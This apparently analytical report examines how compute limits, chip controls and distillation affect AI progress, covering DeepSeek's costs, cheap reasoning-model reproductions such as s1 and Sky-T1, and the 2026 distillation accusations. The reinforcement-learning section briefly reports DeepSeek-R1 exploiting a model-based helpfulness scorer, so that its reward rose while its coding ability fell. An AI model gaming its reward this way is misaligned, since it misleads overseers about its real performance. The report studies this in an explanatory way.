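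Some methods take few operations to develop but a lot of hardware. Developing PTD-P, a way to divide training among chips, required hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Someone with one server could not have developed it, but would have no use for it either.

Newer discoveries took much more compute. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about five GPU-years. Only one of the eight, a way to spread work evenly within a mixture-of-experts model, would have been possible under a limit of 10^22 FLOP. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute used for a discovery rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware will reach about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that limits at that level may slow progress, although they would still be far below what leading developers used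 to train models in 2025. A limit that would have allowed half of past discoveries could therefore block most future ones.

The catalogue excludes methods that closed companies never published and everything discovered about post-training. It also leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large runs, so it understates how much compute the research took. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and look for methods that suit small machines. The figures show roughly how much compute researchers used when chips were plentiful, which may be more than they needed.

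### Finding a method and benefiting from it

The transformer took little compute to discover, but it is scale-dependent, meaning it helps mainly in large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods compute-dependent, and uses "compute-independent" for methods that help about equally in runs of every size. The paper estimates the gains from seven well-known methods using published results, then tests five of them on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

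Several of the methods concern attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention stores less information about them. FlashAttention does the same calculations as standard attention but moves data around the chip more efficiently. RoPE represents the order of the tokens, and layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range.

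Each test model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took. A gain below 1 means the method made training slower, as measured in steps.

| Method | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compute-dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
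| Mixture of experts | Compute-dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | Compute-independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | Compute-independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

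A method with a gain of 1 can still have practical benefits. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of steps, and multi-query attention mainly makes finished models faster to run.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if everyone's compute stopped growing, because compute-independent methods work on any hardware. The results support this only weakly. The combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it may be much smaller in a model thousands of times larger. The paper reports a gain of 0.96 from sparse attention in the larger model, but by its own definition the gain should be at least 1, because the model reached a lower loss with sparse attention (3.418) than without it (3.542). The models also trained for only about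 a twelfth of the steps that a full run of this kind needs.

The published results, including the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, are better evidence that the largest gains need large runs. Henry Josephson, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a newsletter for Epoch AI that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

Davidson objected that researchers may be able to predict from small experiments how a method will behave in large ones. He noted that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that what leading companies call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains, but more than most independent researchers have. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said in a 2025 interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues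 that Google's researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and move those that succeed to larger experiments. A developer with one server can do only the small-scale tests.

Small developers do best with compute-independent methods because they can both discover and use them. Large companies still have an advantage with these methods because they can test many more ideas.

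### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a developer using good methods to make up for a shortage of chips. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues infer that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models close to the best.

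That inference is reasonable, but DeepSeek still had many chips. Its 2.788 million chip-hours would take one chip 318 years, or an eight-chip server 40 years. The reported cost of $5.6 million comes to about $2 per chip-hour, which is a rental rate. If Meta used its compute inefficiently, as many people in the field believe, the elevenfold difference from Llama also exaggerates the effect of DeepSeek's methods.

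DeepSeek also had to develop some of its methods. In Barnett's catalogue, the experiments behind its five innovations used a total of about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 43 GPU-years. That total excludes any failed experiments and is roughly a sixth of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for V3 itself. A university laboratory with eight H100s would have needed more than five years to repeat the successful experiments, and it could not have trained the model even with free access to DeepSeek's paper. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important innovations were compute-dependent.

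### How much a shortage of chips slows research

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a simple formula for the effect of compute on the discovery of methods:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the researchers work, and research compute is what they use for experiments. If both double, progress doubles. If research compute falls to a tenth and labour stays the same, progress falls to 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of its former rate. The exponents are one researcher's judgement, and the article considers two other pairs somewhat plausible. They give quite different results:

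| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Progress after a tenfold cut in compute | Extra labour needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 2.7-fold |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 35% | 6.6-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 20% | 215-fold |

With the middle pair, the compute needed for an ability would fall 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If the slowdown lasted, a 100-fold reduction would take about 12 years instead of 4.2. This applies only if governments cut everyone's research compute. A single developer that loses nine-tenths of its chips can still read what others publish, so how fast it makes its own discoveries matters much less. Secrecy and chip controls therefore reinforce each other, because a developer that can't read the leaders' methods has to find its own with the chips it has.

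The formula is meant for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Beyond that, one input may no longer substitute for the other; for example, a brilliant team with no chips cannot test anything.

The formula also ignores the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes it with a standard equation from the economics of research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

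*A* is the efficiency of the best methods, and *E* is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, so a one-off cut in research compute slows progress temporarily, while slower growth in compute slows it permanently.

If training compute and research compute grow together, halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of the task length that models can complete. When the equation also includes researchers, the slowdown is slightly smaller, at about 45%. The paper applies the result to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Models would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the earlier trend implies.

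These delays depend on the assumption that research is limited by compute, not labour. Compute, staff and ability grew together between 2019 and 2025, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which mattered most. AI systems that do research could provide a better test, because they increase the supply of labour much faster than companies can build data centres.

### What changes when AI does the research

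METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

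Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is only part of the compute a company uses. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. If labour and research compute rose by the same factor, METR's 80% would divide into 44% for AI and 36% for the extra chips under Redwood Research's exponents. Tadepalli infers the rise in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, without records of that compute. Anthropic certainly had more chips to assign, since Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that went to serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the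 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how they allocate compute, and a few years of such figures would largely settle the question.

If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow AI-driven research as well as human research. They might slow AI-driven research more, because AI researchers themselves run on chips. If AI did all the research and the amount of AI labour were proportional to compute, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce both terms in Redwood Research's formula tenfold, and progress would fall to 10% instead of 35%.

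For now, AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. With research compute fixed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double software progress. A July note from METR (2026) gives the same figure for research and development as a whole.

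AI has made its clearest gains where experiments need little compute. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. In Barnett's catalogue, 13 of the 36 innovations made training more efficient without changing the mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Developers with few chips could find more such methods by running a good open-weight model as a researcher. They would still need large runs to find out which compute-dependent methods work.

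Leading developers may be able to make much more progress without new chips. Better methods produce AI systems that are better at research, and those systems then find still better methods. Davidson uses *r* for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates even with fixed hardware if *r* is above 1, and slows as ideas get harder to find if *r* is below 1. Methods that depend on compute make past values of *r* look too high, but Davidson thinks the error is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months.

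If *r* is above 1, freezing the supply of chips would not stop a leading developer, because the chips it already has would be enough for rapid progress. A developer with one server would be in a much weaker position, because its AI researchers and its experiments would have to share the same eight chips.

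## What the cheap reproductions of reasoning models showed

In January 2025, NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a reasoning model in 19 hours on one server with eight H100s, for about $450. The model matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several maths and coding tests. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months earlier without explaining how it worked. Within weeks, other small groups had trained reasoning models with even less compute. Headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) gave the impression that almost anyone could now do what OpenAI had done.

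### Copying a stronger model's solutions

The cheapest projects used a form of distillation. They fine-tuned a finished model, meaning they trained it a little further, on a small set of problems with long worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. By learning to predict those solutions token by token, the model picks up habits such as checking a result or trying a second approach.

NovaSky's *Sky-T1* started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team collected solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, threw out those with wrong answers and used another model to tidy the remaining 17,000.

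In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from the same Alibaba model but trained it on only 1,000 solutions, written by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $21 at the roughly $3 per chip-hour that NovaSky paid. The choice of problems mattered a lot. They picked hard and varied ones from a pool of 59,029, and the resulting model solved 50% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American maths competition for strong school students. With 1,000 problems chosen at random, it solved 37%. Training on the whole pool took 394 chip-hours and brought no clear improvement over the 1,000 selected problems.

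They also improved the finished model's results by making it reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, their software prevented it and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistakes. This used more inference compute and raised the AIME score to 56.7% before the gains flattened out.

Muennighoff and colleagues give these scores, in per cent. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions.

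| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

s1 beat o1-preview at maths, but it was 14 points behind in science and well behind the full o1 on AIME. Small differences in the table mean little, because AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and NovaSky measured the starting model at 16.7% instead of 26.7%. NovaSky contributed an open recipe but no new level of ability, since Sky-T1 scored lower on AIME than QwQ, the same-sized model it learned from, which anyone could already download.

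s1 did worse on a newer exam, AIME 2025, scoring 26.7% without the added "Wait", compared with 70% for R1 and 80.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's solutions to the 1,000 training questions with R1's, and the score rose to 50%. The starting model, questions and training procedure stayed the same, so most of the improvement probably came from R1's better solutions.

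### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes R1-Zero, a version built on the V3 base model that learned to reason entirely this way.

R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt *i* earned a reward *r_i*, and the training procedure compared it with the rest of the group:

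*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

A positive *A_i* makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A_i* is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

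This is why the starting model matters so much. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. That probability is 93% when *p* is 15.6%, R1-Zero's AIME score at the start of training. When *p* is 0.1%, it is only 1.6%, and nearly all the compute used on the problem is wasted.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model generated about 5.3 million attempts in total, whereas s1 was trained on 1,000 solutions, each used five times. DeepSeek added several more stages for the final R1, including fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, to make its output more readable and improve its ordinary writing.

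Small groups reproduced R1's training method within about a week of its release. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published code for training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on two GPUs to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 maths problems and report that long reasoning and self-correction emerged. They had done many of their experiments before R1 came out.

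Both projects showed that the method works on modest hardware, but only for narrow tasks. DeepSeek's own early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. NovaSky had the same problem when fine-tuning models with fewer than 32 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues may have succeeded because they started from a model that Alibaba had specialised for maths.

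DeepSeek also compared the two methods directly on a Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's solutions instead. Fine-tuning also took less computing power, but it required R1 to exist already. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond the existing level may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

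The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. When DeepSeek used another model to score helpfulness, R1 learned to exploit the scoring, and its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. A computer can test whether attack software works but can't easily test whether a procedure for growing a pathogen would, so cheap reinforcement learning is likely to help more with hacking than with biological weapons.

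### What the $50 leaves out

Training R1 took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers the reinforcement learning and the preparation of the fine-tuning examples. It leaves out trial runs on a smaller model, two abandoned approaches and, most importantly, the base model, V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the pre-training of V3 at about 2.66 million chip-hours, so teaching it to reason added about 5.5% to the chip time.

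For s1 the disproportion is far greater. At 40% of peak speed, its training took:

16 chips × 1,560 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 10^19 FLOP

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives 18 trillion tokens as the size of the pre-training data. If the 32-billion-weight model saw all of it, pre-training took:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the base model took about 350,000 times as much compute as the widely reported fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The base model's training would take about 275 GPU-years and cost nearly $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The ratio is even larger if the fine-tuning compute is estimated from the number of tokens. The examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and five passes over them take about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, so the chips used for fine-tuning probably ran at less than 40% of their peak.

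Preparing the examples took compute as well. The 59,029 solutions in the original pool average 3,600 tokens of reasoning, for a total of about 210 million tokens. Google hasn't published the size of the Gemini model that wrote them, but even a model with 32 billion active weights would need about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP to write that much, more than s1's training run used. That figure excludes the compute used to train Gemini itself.

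Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their training taught the model very little. They think the base model had already been exposed to a lot of reasoning during pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples "just" activated the ability. Several results fit this explanation. Only 54% of the Gemini solutions were correct, so the model can hardly have gained much from the answers themselves, and adding 58,000 more examples made no clear difference. Alibaba had also pre-trained the starting model on specialised maths and code data, then fine-tuned it on step-by-step solutions and applied reinforcement learning.

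Activation can't fully explain these results, however. Even when the starting model answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it did not match s1. DeepSeek's version of the same model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, also did much better than s1 on AIME 2024, though it had a stronger teacher too. Whatever the explanation, a small group can do this cheaply only if someone else has already trained a capable base model.

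### Whether free base models defeat the scarcity argument

The ratio of 350,000 is a good argument against the claim that $50 now buys a reasoning model from scratch, but a much weaker one for compute controls, because Alibaba released the base model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

No plausible limit on chips would stop projects of this size. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave s1's 16 H100s unmonitored. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, but s1 used only a thousandth of that, and Sky-T1 used about a fiftieth (2 × 10^20 FLOP).

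R1's own training, by contrast, would have needed approval, because its 147,000 chip-hours come to roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would take just over a year to do the same work. Chip controls could plausibly interfere with reinforcement learning on the scale of R1, but not with fine-tuning on R1's outputs.

Memory may limit cheap reproductions more than the number of operations does. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so repeating s1's training on it would take only slightly more FLOP than s1 did. But training all the weights in the ordinary way needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or roughly 11 terabytes for R1, which is the memory of about 135 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would finish within minutes or hours and could be rented for a few hundred dollars an hour, though a rental company can refuse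 a customer. Adjusting only a small share of the weights, or fine-tuning a smaller model, would take less memory.

The scarcity argument now applies only to abilities that no released model can supply, and these projects did not test it there, because each aimed at a level that another model had already reached. They are strong evidence about how techniques spread. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but within about four months DeepSeek had published a method that reached similar scores, and university groups had working versions of their own. Secrecy about this kind of technique may delay a leading company's competitors by months instead of years. But the success of a group that follows four months later, with a downloaded base model and another model's outputs to train on, reveals little about how much compute the first model with a new ability will need.

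### How much reinforcement learning could grow

R1's reasoning stage used 5.5% as much chip time as V3's pre-training, so developers had plenty of room to expand it. A stage ten times as large would have taken 170 GPU-years and cost about $2.9 million, and one eighteen times as large would have equalled V3's pre-training.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math exam, up from 39.2% for V3. On a test of real software repairs, where DeepSeek had used very little reinforcement learning, the score rose only from 42% to 49.2%. Reinforcement learning takes more compute on longer tasks, because the model has to write out every attempt before a program can check it. If each attempt takes ten times as many tokens, the same 5.3 million attempts need at least ten times the compute.

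Leading developers rarely disclose how they divide their training compute, so the share that now goes to reinforcement learning is uncertain. Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models is only a loose limit, because the compute used for reinforcement learning could have grown more than 400-fold since R1 without exceeding it.

Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, not university groups with one server, built the open-weight models that came within a few months of the leaders in 2026. Those short lags therefore don't show whether cheap reproduction still works as well as it did. The releases do give small groups much better starting points than Qwen2.5. But if the leaders now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a small group will find it harder to repeat that training and will depend even more on copying solutions from a model that has had it.

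## How far distillation replaces training compute

The university groups that reproduced reasoning models for a few hundred dollars trained their models on a stronger model's solutions. Large AI companies use the same technique on a much bigger scale, and American officials and companies now credit it with much of China's progress in AI. If they are right, a company could partly make up for a shortage of chips by querying someone else's model.

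Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the word mostly for training on text that a stronger model wrote. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, or write new problems for the student.

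### What a student can learn

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already done the reinforcement learning, including the failed attempts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of text to distil R1 into smaller models. Training Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 once on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or three weeks on one H100. Pre-training the same model took about 4,500 times as much compute.

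R1's students kept more of its skill at maths than of its ability in science (scores in per cent):

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

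The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only severalfold for GPQA. It tentatively guesses that the saving is also severalfold across a broad range of skills, partly because people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

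Much of the benefit comes from training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on outputs from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the teachers' worked reasoning. The reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the student scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for answers alone. The untuned model scored under 1% on GSM8K, so some of the improvement there may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

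A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared very small students and found that the student taught by a reasoning model wrote the best summaries, while a student with a different teacher was best at classifying text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation usually helped, but that on some tasks students did worse than before distillation, and a stronger teacher did not reliably fix this. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often get the best results from a smaller one.

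Distillation also can't replace all of the later training. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert notes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. He thinks distillation is therefore becoming less important. It gives a model its first examples of a new skill, but the developer still has a great deal of work to do after that.

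A developer that relies on distillation normally trails its source, because it can copy only abilities that a model it can query already has, and the source's owner moves on while the developer collects the material and trains on it. But a distilled model can overtake its source. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. A distilled model can also learn from several source models and then improve through its own reinforcement learning. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, therefore overstated the case when he said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

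### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, mostly to gain skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

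The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that by September Anthropic had found campaigns by seven China-based laboratories and attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, so some of those exchanges may have served customers instead of training. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot later that month.

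The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

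The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but don't estimate how much ability the companies gained. Some of their dates also conflict with the models' release dates. They write that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, well after R1, so they could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models.

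The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 has a similar difficulty, because the two models were released only 15 days apart. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in that time. Braden Hancock, a researcher quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), thought it almost impossible to train so strong a model on Fable 5 so quickly, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have used some Fable data, since two weeks is long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on a few billion tokens, but that is too little time for Fable to explain most of K3's ability. Moonshot could, however, have learned from older Claude models for much longer.

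China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, ABC News' source. The commerce ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that compete with the Chinese ones, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions on China. The agencies published their advisory shortly before planned talks between the American and Chinese presidents. American companies also distil models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's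 models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation in China had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Government documents encouraged distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not tell companies to use American models.

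These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but not that it explains China's position. An official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### How much compute the copied text could replace

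Interconnects assumes that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Using that range and Anthropic's counts of exchanges, the table shows the compute needed to train once on all the text, assuming a model with 37 billion active weights, like R1. A model with more active weights would need proportionally more compute.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens | GPU-years to train on them |
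|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February account) | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.03–0.07 |
| Moonshot (February account) | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 0.6–1.5 |
| MiniMax (February account) | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 2.3–5.7 |
| Moonshot (May to July) | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 4–10 |

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considers DeepSeek's share negligible but thinks the amounts MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a fully open model he worked on, came to about 20 billion tokens. He still doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' results. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek collected the least of the three and still makes some of China's strongest models.

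However, the number of tokens is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek's share is close to the 4 billion tokens used to teach R1's reasoning to much smaller models. DeepSeek probably gained less because it already had a good reasoning model, but a similar amount of text could help a great deal if it covered a skill the student model lacked. Nobody has published a controlled measurement of what these companies gained. Sokhansanj wants the government testers at CAISI to measure it and to check whether open-weight teachers would have been as useful.

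### Whether distillation weakens or strengthens the case for chip controls

Distillation lets a company get some of the benefit of a large training run without owning the chips for it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* concludes that it partly circumvents export controls. Interconnects calls it a shortcut to more compute, which is accurate because the teacher runs on its owner's chips. If a teacher had 400 billion active weights (an invented figure), generating 400 billion tokens would take about 25 GPU-years of work that the student's developer doesn't have to do on its own chips.

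Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, so controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. It adds that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed.

The first part of Anthropic's argument is weak if it refers only to collecting text and training on it. Even the largest amount in the table would take only about 10 GPU-years, or 120 H100s for a month, compared with about 260 GPU-years for DeepSeek's V3. If a company can still train a model like V3 under export controls, those controls would not stop it from fine-tuning that model on Claude's answers.

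The argument is much stronger if it includes everything else a competitive model needs, because chip controls can limit both training the base model and running the reinforcement learning. Interconnects agrees with Anthropic up to this point and expects restricting GPU sales to achieve much more than trying to restrict distillation, which may be nearly impossible to stop completely.

But even if developers still need chips, distillation can reduce how many they need. Suppose it saves a factor of four, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold". If chip controls left a company with a tenth of a leader's compute, it would then perform as if it had four-tenths. At the threefold and sixfold yearly rates used earlier, progress in methods would take about 15 and 9 months, respectively, to save as much compute. On these numbers, distillation cancels more than half of the controls' effect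 on a logarithmic scale, but not all of it.

The average saving may understate how much compute distillation saves on dangerous abilities. Epoch AI expects much larger savings for a developer that wants only a narrow skill, as the MATH results suggest. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Anthropic thinks the safeguards around such abilities are unlikely to survive distillation, though Sokhansanj says this still needs study.

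### The owner of the teacher as a second gatekeeper

A developer that wants to distil a closed model needs answers from its owner's servers. The owner can refuse to provide them, much as a cloud company can cut off a customer. It can also keep its strongest model private or hide the model's written reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of the reasoning still helped student models, though less than the full text did.

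Owners may also be able to make the answers less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this by letting a model reason normally, then rewriting its reasoning before student models trained on it. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion weights did worse after training on the rewritten text. Instructing the model itself to write unhelpful reasoning hardly worked, and student accuracy stayed within 3% of the level reached on unaltered text. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive.

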